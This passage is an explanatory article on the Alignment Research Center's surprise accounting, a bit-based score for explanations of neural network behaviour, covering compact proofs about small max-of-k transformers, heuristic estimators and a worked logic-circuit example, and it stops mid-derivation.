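# Surprise accounting: the Alignment Research Center's way of scoring explanations of model behaviour

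## Why ARC wanted a score for explanations

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of why a neural network, or any other computation, behaves as it does. Jacob Hilton (2024) set it out for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC is a research organisation that looks for ways to keep advanced AI systems from behaving dangerously. The score adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once the explanation is known. A lower total means a better explanation.

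Surprise accounting addresses what counts as an explanation, a question interpretability researchers had left vague. Suppose a network has memorised a list of facts. Copying out the list describes the network's behaviour completely, but it is not obvious that such a lookup table explains anything. The Alignment Research Center compares the lookup table with other accounts by their total surprise. An account that uses some regularity in how the network generalises may have a lower total, which would make it the better explanation. If no account has a lower total than the lookup table, the lookup table is good enough.

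Surprise is used here in its information-theory sense, where an event of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, carry 10. If someone learns that the coin has heads on both sides, the ten heads carry 0 bits. But two-headed coins are rare, so the score also includes the surprise of learning that the coin is two-headed.

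ARC developed the score while trying to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a specification. For a neural network, this could mean proving that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter how the network classifies it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a trained network to find the algorithm its weights implement, for instance by identifying a neuron that responds to curves and tracing the weights that make it do so. ARC hoped that a deep enough understanding of a network's internals would let researchers verify that it will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw.

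### Proofs about a small transformer

With funding from ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a deliberately simple case in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer and a single attention head, which sets how much weight each input receives. Across 151 models with different random starting points, the average accuracy was 0.9992. Four numbers allow 16,777,216 inputs, and the researchers could not feasibly check every case for longer inputs.

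The algorithm inside these models is simple. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output. A single direction, corresponding to size, accounts for nearly all of the matrix that sets the attention weights. The matrix's largest singular value is about 7,800, and the next is about 13.

Each proof in the paper establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy. The first part of a proof is a general argument that a certain computation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. The second is a record of running that computation on one model's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting arithmetic operations.

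In a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, the lead author, Gross, observed that existing tests of an interpretation measure only its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model does. A complete record of the model running on every relevant input is perfectly faithful, but it is too long to be useful for many purposes.

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, ranging from brute force to much shorter computations. The shortest possible proof is trivial and shows only that accuracy is at least zero.

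| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | about 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | about 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | about 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Trivial | almost none | 0 |

The cubic proof uses a convexity property of these models. A model is right on an input if it is right on every simpler input that keeps the original's largest number and last number and contains at most one other value from it. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of input length. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, with a loss of less than five percentage points.

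To use less than cubic compute, a proof has to bound parts of the model separately, and the averaging trick shows how knowledge of the model can tighten those bounds. Suppose the proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Adding the minimum of f to the minimum of g takes little compute, but y can then take different values in f and g, so the bound comes out too low. If g depends mainly on y, researchers can add its average over z to f and minimise only the small remainder separately. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy with the same compute. It works because the researchers already knew which components of the model barely vary.

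Shorter proofs therefore gave looser bounds, and the short ones could guarantee little unless they used an understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of equal length that treat the attention matrix as having only one direction. The bound was tighter for models in which this was closer to true. The evidence for that link is suggestive, since the trend accounted for about 41% of the variation in the proofs where it was clearest. The strategies also worked on longer inputs. For models that read twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, while the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

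All of this concerns a one-layer toy model in 2024. By October of that year, slides from the Topos Institute (2024) listed further case studies on modular arithmetic and group operations. The modular arithmetic work added the multilayer perceptrons that the first models lacked, and the group operations work used proofs as a ground truth for comparing rival interpretations. The slides also covered sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features. The slides' list of open problems for scaling still began with "fix noise". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to assess mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them.

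### Why ARC did not expect proofs to scale

ARC welcomed the result that shorter proofs explain more, but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It argued that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour in question. Each interaction leaves an error term, and the proof has to use the worst possible value for that term.

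Gross had measured this in the max-of-four model. Removing the main direction from the model's attention computation leaves a product of four matrices that look like noise. The proof depends on the largest difference between two entries in the same row of that product, which is about 1.85. A standard bound on the finished product gives 10.7. Bounding the four matrices separately and multiplying the results takes less computation but gives about 43, and a cruder measure of matrix size gives more than 2,700. The real errors do not compound this way, but nobody had a short argument for why not. In the published experiments, bounding the matrices separately guaranteed essentially nothing about the model's accuracy, even though the network had only one layer.

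ARC argues more generally that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Mathematicians believe that the digits of π behave like random digits, and cryptographers believe the same of the outputs of certain hash functions, because there appears to be no pattern. Proving such claims seems infeasible. If a network's good behaviour depends partly on thousands of small effects being unrelated, proving that the network behaves well is hard for the same reason.

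In their work on compact proofs, Gross and colleagues share much of this diagnosis but draw a less firm conclusion. They call compounding noise a key obstacle, and they speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable description of why errors don't accumulate across layers. But they treat scaling as an open question that depends on whether interpretability will scale, and they hold that the challenges in writing proofs "are in fact challenges in understanding networks". On that view, a loose bound is informative because it shows which part of the model nobody yet understands. ARC's objection is strongest where there is nothing further to understand. Gross and colleagues allow for this case too, and one remedy they propose, citing ARC's work, is to replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case heuristic ones.

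### Heuristic explanations

ARC's alternative is to assume, rather than prove, that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and to make a best guess on that basis. ARC calls such a guess a heuristic explanation or heuristic argument, and in later work, such as *AlgZoo*, a mechanistic estimate. For example, to estimate how often 0 appears among the decimal digits of π, one treats the digits as uniformly random and answers one time in ten.

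Interpretability researchers already reason this way. The Alignment Research Center's example is a circuit in an image classifier, in which an "early" curve-detecting neuron feeds a "late" one. A researcher reads the weights between them and concludes that the early neuron helps to drive the late one. A proof would also have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the effect. The researcher presumes that there is none, and revises the conclusion if a colleague later finds one. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. Confidence in it comes from searching thoroughly for structure rather than from covering every possibility, as a proof does.

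The idea goes back to Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The presumption is a default rule for estimating the probability that A and B are both true, which is to multiply their estimated probabilities when there is no information on how the two are related. They credit the principle to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao and use his example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, and infinitely many in all. Accounting for known relations between the two events, such as x + 2 being odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%.

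The same reasoning can fail completely. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1, until we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The failure is subtler for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. Assuming independence leads to the prediction that whole-number solutions almost surely exist, but a formula that links large solutions to smaller ones reduces the probability from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a heuristic argument express only the uncertainty due to chance, not the risk that someone will notice a new relation.

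To make such reasoning precise, the three authors proposed to look for a heuristic estimator, an efficient procedure that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a calculation showing that the first digit is 5, it should rise to 90.5, and given another showing that the second is 4, it should return to 90. A heuristic estimator is most like a proof checker, except that it always gives an answer, even without a valid proof.

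Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and knew of no procedure with all six. They also warned that sound arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, which is further from the truth if B and C are both −1, because the sum is then −1. Someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. A valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter how it was found, but a heuristic argument could succeed through luck or selection. A score can guard against this by penalizing each free choice in the argument.

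### A heuristic estimate for the same task

ARC tried the approach on the task from the compact proofs. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, a January 2024 draft, Wu analysed a model that reads ten numbers. For each possible value of the largest number, the method estimates how much attention that number receives, and uses this to estimate the scores for each output. It stores a probability distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution, and treats quantities as independent where tracking the relation between them would be hard. The calculation takes about three seconds. It estimated the trained model's accuracy at 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. For models that read ten numbers, the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues guarantees an accuracy of 0.914 on average, while the true accuracy is about 0.999.

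The comparison is loose because Wu estimated "soft" accuracy, the average probability that the model places on the right answer, and used only inputs without repeated numbers, whereas the proofs bound the share of right answers over all inputs. Guessing 1 for such a well-trained model would also have missed by just 0.0001. A harder test was to add random noise to every weight and estimate the accuracy of 100 of the resulting models. Those estimates averaged about 2.5 percentage points too high, whereas a proved lower bound can never be above the true accuracy.

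Running the model on a few thousand random inputs would also have given a good estimate of its accuracy, and Wu measured the noisy models' true accuracy that way. The argument for the longer method is that sampling does not show why a model is accurate and usually misses rare events. Wu notes in a later thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), that n random inputs reveal almost nothing about behaviour with a probability far below 1/n, and a catastrophic failure might be that rare. ARC has since made outperforming random sampling its main goal, as it explains in *Competing with sampling* (2025).

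Wu's draft also helps show who deserves credit for surprise accounting. Hilton wrote the 2024 post that explains the method, but the term was in use at ARC at least five months earlier, since Wu lists it among the draft's open questions. Paul Christiano's documented contributions are to the wider agenda. He co-wrote the 2022 paper and advised the compact proofs project. Wu had not yet done the accounting for the max-of-ten argument, but strongly suspected that its surprise would exceed the budget, which roughly corresponds to the number of parameters in the model.

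## The two terms, worked through on a logic circuit

As a formula, with every term in bits, the score is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation covers every fact in the explanation that could have been otherwise. The Alignment Research Center also describes it as the number of free parameters in the explanation. The surprise given the explanation is log2(1/p), where p is the probability of the behaviour for someone who knows only the explanation.

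The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. The work on compact proofs had no way to weigh length against tightness, so readers could not tell from the figures alone whether the cubic proof or the shorter but looser sub-cubic one was the better explanation. Surprise accounting measures both terms in bits, so they can be added. An extra detail is worth including if it removes more bits than it adds.

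Christiano and colleagues had sketched such a sum in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They scored an argument by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the phenomenon, minus the argument's length. If each step adds one bit of surprise, this score is total surprise with the sign reversed. They used it to show why checking every case explains so little. An exhaustive proof about a circuit with n inputs has 2^n steps, and each step seems to work out by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it is meant to explain. They thought their exact formula was unreasonable, because an argument's length is a poor measure of how surprising its steps are. ARC's later accounting counts only results that could have come out differently. *AlgZoo*, for example, assigns no surprise to a step that does not depend on the model's parameters.

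### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton illustrated the formula in June 2024 with a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves read the same 8 inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Any wire leading into one of these gates may also have a NOT gate on it. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

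Eight inputs allow 2^8 = 256 combinations. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each combination, so each TRUE output carries 1 bit of surprise. If we treat the 256 outputs as independent, their surprises add up to 256 bits. The missing explanation adds 0 bits, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256, which is also the number of cases a brute-force proof would check.

A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. This explanation has 1 bit of surprise, assuming the gate was equally likely to be an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise for each of the 256 cases is now log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits. The explanation removes almost 150 bits of surprise from the outputs, but it doesn't prove that the circuit always outputs TRUE, since an OR gate can output FALSE.

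### The pattern of NOT gates

Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the 8 pairs of wires that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the 7 later pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. The two wires in each of these 15 pairs could have matched or differed, so the pattern contributes 15 bits of surprise. Adding the bit for the final OR brings the surprise of the explanation to 16 bits.

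Because of the pattern, the two halves tend to disagree, and an OR gate is more likely to output TRUE when its inputs disagree. The correlation between corresponding wires is −1 at the first layer of gates, −0.5 at the second, −0.25 at the third and −0.125 at the final gate. The Alignment Research Center leaves the precise argument for this halving as an exercise.

To do the exercise, write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. A NOT then changes the sign, and the other two gates become:

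AND(x, y) = (−1 + x + y + xy)/2

OR(x, y) = (1 + x + y − xy)/2

Let x and y be the inputs to a gate in the top half, and x′ and y′ the inputs to its counterpart in the bottom half. Suppose that each of the four averages 0 and that both xx′ and yy′ average −r, so the correlation within each pair is −r. The x pair and the y pair depend on different circuit inputs, so they are independent of each other. When the two gates' outputs are multiplied together, every term containing an unmatched variable averages to zero. What remains depends on the types of the two gates:

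- If both are AND or both are OR, the product averages (1 − 2r + r²)/4 = (1 − r)²/4.
- If one is AND and the other is OR, it averages −(1 + 2r + r²)/4 = −(1 + r)²/4.

Nobody has noticed a pattern in the gate types yet, so the two cases are equally likely. Their average is −4r/8 = −r/2, which is half the previous correlation. The individual outputs still average 0, because an AND averages −1/2 and an OR averages +1/2. A NOT on both wires of a pair flips both signs and does not change their product, so the same calculation applies at the next layer.

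ARC says informally that opposite gates maintain the anticorrelation and matching gates eliminate it. This is exact at the first layer, where r = 1 gives −1 and 0. It is only approximate at the second layer, where r = 0.5 gives −0.5625 and +0.0625, but the average of these two values is still exactly half of −0.5.

A correlation of −0.125 at the final OR raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The surprise given the explanation is then 256 × log2(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17 bits. The explanation is fifteen bits longer, but it reduces the surprise by slightly more than that.

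### The pattern of AND and OR gates

Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are 7 such pairs of gates, so this pattern adds 7 bits to the surprise of the explanation, bringing it to 23.

De Morgan's laws now account for the behaviour completely. NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and NOT (a OR b) is the same as (NOT a) AND (NOT b). Opposite gates with opposite inputs therefore always have opposite outputs. The NOT gates on the first wires give corresponding gates opposite inputs, so their outputs are opposite too. The later NOTs come in matching pairs, so the values stay opposite through every layer. The final gate receives a value and its negation, and the OR of those is always TRUE. In the formula above, opposite gates with r = 1 give −(1 + 1)²/4 = −1 at every layer, so the correlation no longer decays. No surprise remains, and the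 total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

### Searching for a better explanation

The Alignment Research Center wanted a score partly so that a computer could search for explanations. It proposed starting from a generic explanation with free parameters, such as a "same" or "different" label for each pair of wires, and adjusting them to reduce total surprise. The adjustments would be made by gradient descent, a method that lowers a score through many small changes. But in the circuit, total surprise does not fall steadily on the way to the best explanation.

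| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR and AND/OR pattern | 8 | 106.25 | 114.25 |
| Final OR and both patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Someone who knows about the final OR and then notices the AND/OR pattern ends up with a worse score. Without the NOT pattern, corresponding inputs are as likely to agree as to disagree, so knowing that the gates are opposite does not change the probability of TRUE. The AND/OR pattern therefore only adds its 7 bits, raising the total to 114.25. Noticing the NOT pattern instead improves the score by less than 0.1 bit. A search that accepts only clear improvements could stop at about 107 bits, even though the complete explanation totals only 23.

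Smaller steps make this worse. If the search labels one pair of wires or gates at a time, the first label adds 1 bit and saves none, whichever pair it is. Labels lower the total only in combination. If the search instead works backwards from the final gate, labelling each layer's gates together with the wires leading out of them, the total falls from 107.25 bits to 79.69, then 68.04, then 66.07, and labelling the input wires brings it to 23. Whether the search stalls therefore depends on which facts it can add in one step.

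ARC hopes to avoid searching for an explanation from scratch by building it while the model trains. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a training process that makes small random changes and keeps those that improve the model. Given a good explanation of the model at one step, the search only has to update it for the next. This is practical only if the explanation changes no more than the model does. ARC thought it plausible that something similar would hold for gradient descent, but had no proof. The circuit has no such series of small changes to follow, because Hilton made the bottom half by copying and negating the whole top half at once.

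An explanation can also be much larger than the rules of the system it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the grid may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that such a pattern matters only if it arises by chance often enough to have an effect. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation could then find the pattern about as quickly as it appears. ARC therefore conjectures that the difficulty of finding an explanation is limited by the computation needed to find and run the model, even when the explanation is longer than the model's description.

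### When to stop looking

The score ranks explanations, but a low total does not by itself rule out a better one. To judge whether to expect one, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares total surprise with the bits of optimization used to produce the behaviour, where selecting one candidate in 2^k takes k bits. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC later adopted this comparison as its definition of "full understanding" for trained models.

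In Hilton's circuit, the optimization can be counted directly. The circuit has 15 gates, each an AND or an OR, and 30 wires, each with or without a NOT, which makes 45 binary choices. He chose the 7 gates and 14 wires of the top half at random. That left 24 choices, which he fixed by negating the top half and joining the halves with an OR. One of the 24 is redundant, because putting a NOT on both wires into the final gate, instead of on neither, would also have given a circuit that always outputs TRUE. The other 23 choices match the 23 bits of the explanation.

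The comparison is also useful before the explanation is complete. A search that has stalled at 107 bits is more than 80 bits above the optimization that went into the circuit, which strongly suggests that the explanation is still missing some structure. This inference rests on what *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the No-Coincidence Principle, the conjecture that when a system behaves in a way that heuristic reasoning would not predict, there must be a structural reason. ARC does not claim to know every kind of structure that might be responsible.

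However, a match is weaker evidence than it may appear. Hilton concluded that the circuit had no further structure to exploit unless his construction was accidentally redundant, and it does contain more redundancy than the one choice above. De Morgan's laws allow any NOT on a gate's output to be moved to its inputs, provided the gate changes type. Doing this throughout both halves gives an equivalent circuit with NOTs only on the wires from the 8 inputs. The explanation then needs 8 facts about those wires, 7 about the pairs of gates and 1 about the final OR, totalling 16 bits. The other 7 pairs of NOTs no longer need checking. Under the rule in *AlgZoo*, the rewriting adds no bits because it works for every circuit of this shape. The 23-bit explanation therefore leaves no surprise in the behaviour but uses more bits than necessary.

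Nobody can count the fixed choices in a trained network this way. The Alignment Research Center instead uses the number of bits in the weights as an upper bound on the optimization, since training cannot select among more networks than the weights can represent. An explanation that takes more bits than the weights therefore falls short of full understanding.

### Memorised facts and hash functions

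In the earlier case of the lookup table, suppose the network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. With no explanation, the total is 1,000 bits, all of it surprise at the behaviour. A table of the answers moves those 1,000 bits into the explanation and leaves the total unchanged. If the answers really are unrelated, training needed about 1,000 bits of optimization to get them all right, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation than the table. If instead a 20-bit rule gives the answers to 900 of the questions, a table is needed only for the other 100, and the total falls to 120 bits.

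The best explanation of Hilton's circuit is also a proof, but surprise accounting can also score explanations that are not proofs. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, the Alignment Research Center would not expect to do better than treating the output as random. Christiano and colleagues worked through such a case with SHA-256, a widely used hash function with a 256-bit output. If the inputs to each operation are independent, essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random, and a given input produces all zeros with probability 2^−256. If the outputs for all 2^256 possible 256-bit inputs are also treated as independent, the chance that at least one is all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

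Christiano and colleagues expect small corrections to such estimates, around 2^−256, to be easy to find, while a correction of 2^−128 would be a major development in cryptanalysis. Until someone finds one that large, a longer explanation would add bits without making the outputs less surprising.

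## What the bits measure, and where the count is disputed

### Why an OR gate costs 1 bit

The 23-bit explanation of Hilton's circuit includes 1 bit for the final OR gate. A reader of his 2024 post asked why the gate is counted as only 1 bit, since an explanation must also specify which gate it means. Picking out one of 15 gates takes almost 4 bits. Specifying the gate's type would also take 4 bits, rather than 1, if a gate could compute any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs.

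Hilton replied that the count assumes a reference class, a set of systems with a probability for each, and treats the given system as a random draw from it. Here the class contains circuits of the same shape in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire has a NOT half the time. The final gate is an OR half the time, so finding an OR there counts as 1 bit of surprise. Hilton conceded that the choice of class is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting.

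A different class changes the totals. Suppose gates could also be XORs, which output TRUE if exactly one input is TRUE, and the three types were equally likely. The final OR would add 1.58 bits. The chance that two corresponding gates are one AND and one OR would fall from 1/2 to 2/9, so each such pair would add 2.17 bits. The same explanation would total about 32 bits instead of 23. It would still score far better than no explanation, but comparing its total with the bits of optimization makes sense only if both counts use the same class.

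Hilton wanted to allow explanations that use different classes, combine several, or rely on "subjective" ones that match no precise set of probabilities. He said that ARC was preparing a paper on these questions, but that the core issue remained unresolved.

The most likely candidate for the promised paper is *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). It came out in October 2024, but nothing in it identifies it as that paper, and the Alignment Research Center dates most of the work to 2023. It mentions surprise accounting only briefly, but it does address where the probabilities should come from.

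The paper starts from the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The principle then suggests that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the earlier example of the twenty digits, the estimate with no arguments is 90. The estimator's prediction of its own estimate once it is given the first digit should also be 90. But an estimator could meet this condition by treating such nested expressions as a special case. The condition also does little to constrain estimates for simple inputs, because every instance of it contains the estimator's own code.

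The researchers therefore replaced the outer estimate with an average over a distribution of expressions, which serves as a reference class. Errors should average zero over the distribution and should not correlate with simple predictors of the answer. This approach had difficulties on two test problems. In one, they proved that finding the best linear combination of two simple estimates can be as hard as counting the solutions to a logic formula. The other problem was estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The combined estimate of the permanent could be negative even for a matrix with no negative entries.

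In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues call the seemingly arbitrary choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation of this approach. They want a method that needs no distribution but have no satisfactory property to propose, so the paper does not resolve the problem Hilton conceded.

### Whether this is just minimum description length

Minimum description length (MDL) is a rule for choosing a model of some data. For each candidate model, one adds the bits needed to write down the model to the bits needed to write down the data with the model's help. The model with the smallest sum wins. The Bayesian information criterion makes a similar trade for statistical models:

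BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the highest probability the model can give to the data. Halving the expression and converting it to bits gives (k/2) log2 n + log2(1/L). With 256 observations, each parameter adds 4 bits.

Hilton's post notes that surprise accounting is similar to the Bayesian information criterion. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues compared their version of the score to how a Bayesian scores a hypothesis, which is to add the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives the data.

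Hilton answers that the methods share an idea but solve different problems. For the circuit, the data might be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. MDL would then favour a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE, or, if it has to contain gates, "x₁ OR NOT x₁". This fits the data perfectly but doesn't explain why the original 15-gate circuit, which surprise accounting takes as given, always outputs TRUE.

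The distinction is sound, but it leaves open what we may do with the circuit without adding to the bit count. If we applied MDL with the circuit as given, a short program could run it on every input and reproduce all 256 outputs. That would leave almost nothing to describe, yet it would explain nothing. Surprise accounting therefore has to count some bits for checking cases one by one.

A related worry is that ARC's example starts from a behaviour already known to hold on every input. People would want to know whether a large network ever does something harmful, but they cannot check every input. Hilton suggested explaining what sampling can establish, then using the explanation to reach a stronger conclusion. For the circuit, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best one for the weaker claim that at least 99% of outputs are TRUE. Someone who found it while explaining that claim could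 then see that all the outputs are TRUE.

### Three ways to price an explanation

Besides argument length and free parameters, ARC has described the surprise of the explanation in a third way. In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues describe surprise accounting as "penalizing arguments for each computation presented in the argument". At least three prices are consistent with ARC's examples:

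- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down.
- Information gain is how far the explanation moves the probabilities for the system's parts away from their default values.
- Computational cost is the work needed to turn the explanation into an estimate.

The first two agree on Hilton's circuit. Learning that the final gate is an OR raises the probability of an OR from 1/2 to 1, an information gain of 1 bit. For two corresponding gates, the default gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Once we know that the gates are opposite, two combinations remain, each with a probability of 1/2, so the gain is log2(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. The seven pairs take 7 bits, as many as it takes to write down seven "same" or "different" labels.

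They differ when a relation between two quantities can be strong or weak. Christiano and colleagues studied circuits that add and multiply numbers, and estimated the average output for random inputs. Take the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The factors average 0 and 1, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 0. The true average is 1, because z₂ appears in both factors. An argument can correct the estimate by making the estimator track the covariance between the factors.

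If we replace z₁ with 10z₁, tracking the covariance still raises the estimate from 0 to 1, and the instruction is no longer than before. But for two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ, the information gain is ½ log2(1/(1 − ρ²)). The larger random term reduces ρ² from 1/2 to 1/101, so the gain drops from 0.5 bits to about 0.007. Two arguments with the same length and the same effect on the estimate can therefore have very different information gains. The reader's objection about the OR gate also affects the two measures differently, because only description length includes the bits needed to specify which gate we mean.

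Neither of these bit counts includes the work of using the explanation. After noticing the pattern of NOT gates, someone still has to carry the correlations through each layer, which the 15 bits leave out. The amount of computation does measure this work, and it can also be used to compare estimators that start from different assumptions. But it is counted in operations, so adding it to the surprise given the explanation would require a way to convert operations into bits.

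### Information hidden in the estimator

If the count ignores the estimator's computation, it is easy to cheat. Suppose an estimator treats every output as a coin flip unless a switch is on, in which case it runs the circuit on all 256 inputs and reports how often the output was TRUE. The explanation is then the word "on", which takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise in the behaviour. The total is 1 bit, compared with 23 for the explanation that shows how the circuit works.

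ARC's accounting prevents this trick by counting 1 bit for each of the 256 outputs, however short the instruction is. Adding bits for computation would also give the switch a high bit count.

Milder cases are harder to rule out. The estimator in Hilton's example has the circuit's wiring built in, including the fact that both halves read the same inputs. The explanation relies on that fact, but the count includes no bits for it. If the estimator left out the wiring, the explanation would have to include it, and the total would rise. The score therefore depends on how we divide information between the estimator and the arguments we give it, and we don't yet have a principle for doing this.

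### Cherry-picked arguments

The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues gives an example of a correct but misleading argument that computes all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones.

To see how surprise accounting would treat this, suppose the sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and each sign is equally likely by default. With no argument, the true sum of 0 has a probability of about 2.5%, or 5.3 bits of surprise. The cherry-picked argument reveals 500 positive signs, which adds 500 bits and raises the estimate to 500. The sum can now be 0 only if every remaining term is −1, which adds another 500 bits. The total is 1,000 bits, so the argument scores far worse than using no argument. This fits the paper's claim that the score would not stop an estimator from being misled but would help a search find better arguments.

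Searching for the lowest total surprise can lead to a one-sided explanation. Suppose component A makes a network do well at a task, component N makes it do worse, and component B makes up for N. An explanation that mentions only A already predicts good performance, and including N and B would add bits without improving the prediction. The explanation with the lowest total therefore leaves them out.

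This matters for one of ARC's intended uses, detecting inputs that a network handles well for a different reason than usual. Suppose that on some strange input, B does nothing and a fourth component, C, makes up for N instead. An explanation containing A, N and B would predict poor performance, so the network's success would show that something unusual had happened. If the explanation contained only A, it would predict success, and nobody would notice that the network had succeeded for a different reason.

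One possible remedy is to run two competing searches, one for arguments that raise the estimate and one for arguments that lower it. But Christiano and colleagues expected that for some self-referential statements, each new argument would have a counterargument and the estimate would swing back and forth forever.

### How surprising is a circuit that always outputs TRUE?

The other half of the score also has a problem. The 256-bit figure for Hilton's unexplained circuit treats the outputs for different inputs as independent coin flips, but within his reference class they are far from independent. The class involves 45 binary choices, so it contains 2^45 circuits. If at least one of them always outputs TRUE, the probability of that behaviour is at least 2^−45, and its surprise is at most 45 bits.

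The following calculation of the exact figure is not ARC's. Each half of the circuit uses each input once, so it outputs TRUE for some inputs and FALSE for others. If the final gate is an AND, the circuit must therefore sometimes output FALSE. If it is an OR, the circuit always outputs TRUE exactly when the bottom half is TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE, which means that the negation of the top half implies the bottom half. Since NOTs are equally likely to be present or absent, the negation of a random half is another random half. We therefore need the probability, q, that one random half implies another.

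At the inputs, two corresponding wires each carry the same input or its negation. One implies the other only if they match, so q = 1/2. At each layer of gates, there are four equally likely cases:

- An AND implies an AND only if the implication holds for both pairs of inputs to the gates, which has probability q².
- An OR implies an OR under the same condition, again with probability q².
- An AND implies an OR if the implication holds for at least one pair, which has probability 2q − q².
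- An OR never implies an AND.

The average is (q² + 2q)/4. Starting from 0.5, q falls to 0.3125 after one layer, 0.181 after two and 0.098 after three. The final gate is an OR half the time, so the probability that a random circuit always outputs TRUE is about 0.049, or 1 in 20. That is 4.3 bits of surprise, rather than 256 or 23. Hilton fixed 23 choices to build his circuit, but it would take only about 20 random draws, on average, to find a circuit with the same behaviour.

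In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC describes meeting the same difficulty when it tried to turn the No-Coincidence Principle into a precise conjecture. It abandoned its first version, which concerned circuits that always output 1, partly because random circuits do not behave like random functions. In some natural reference classes, such as deep layered circuits, most circuits give the same output for every input.

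Exact probabilities cause a more basic problem for the score. Let E be the facts in an explanation and B the behaviour. Then

total surprise = log2(1/P(E)) + log2(1/P(B given E)) = log2(1/P(E and B)).

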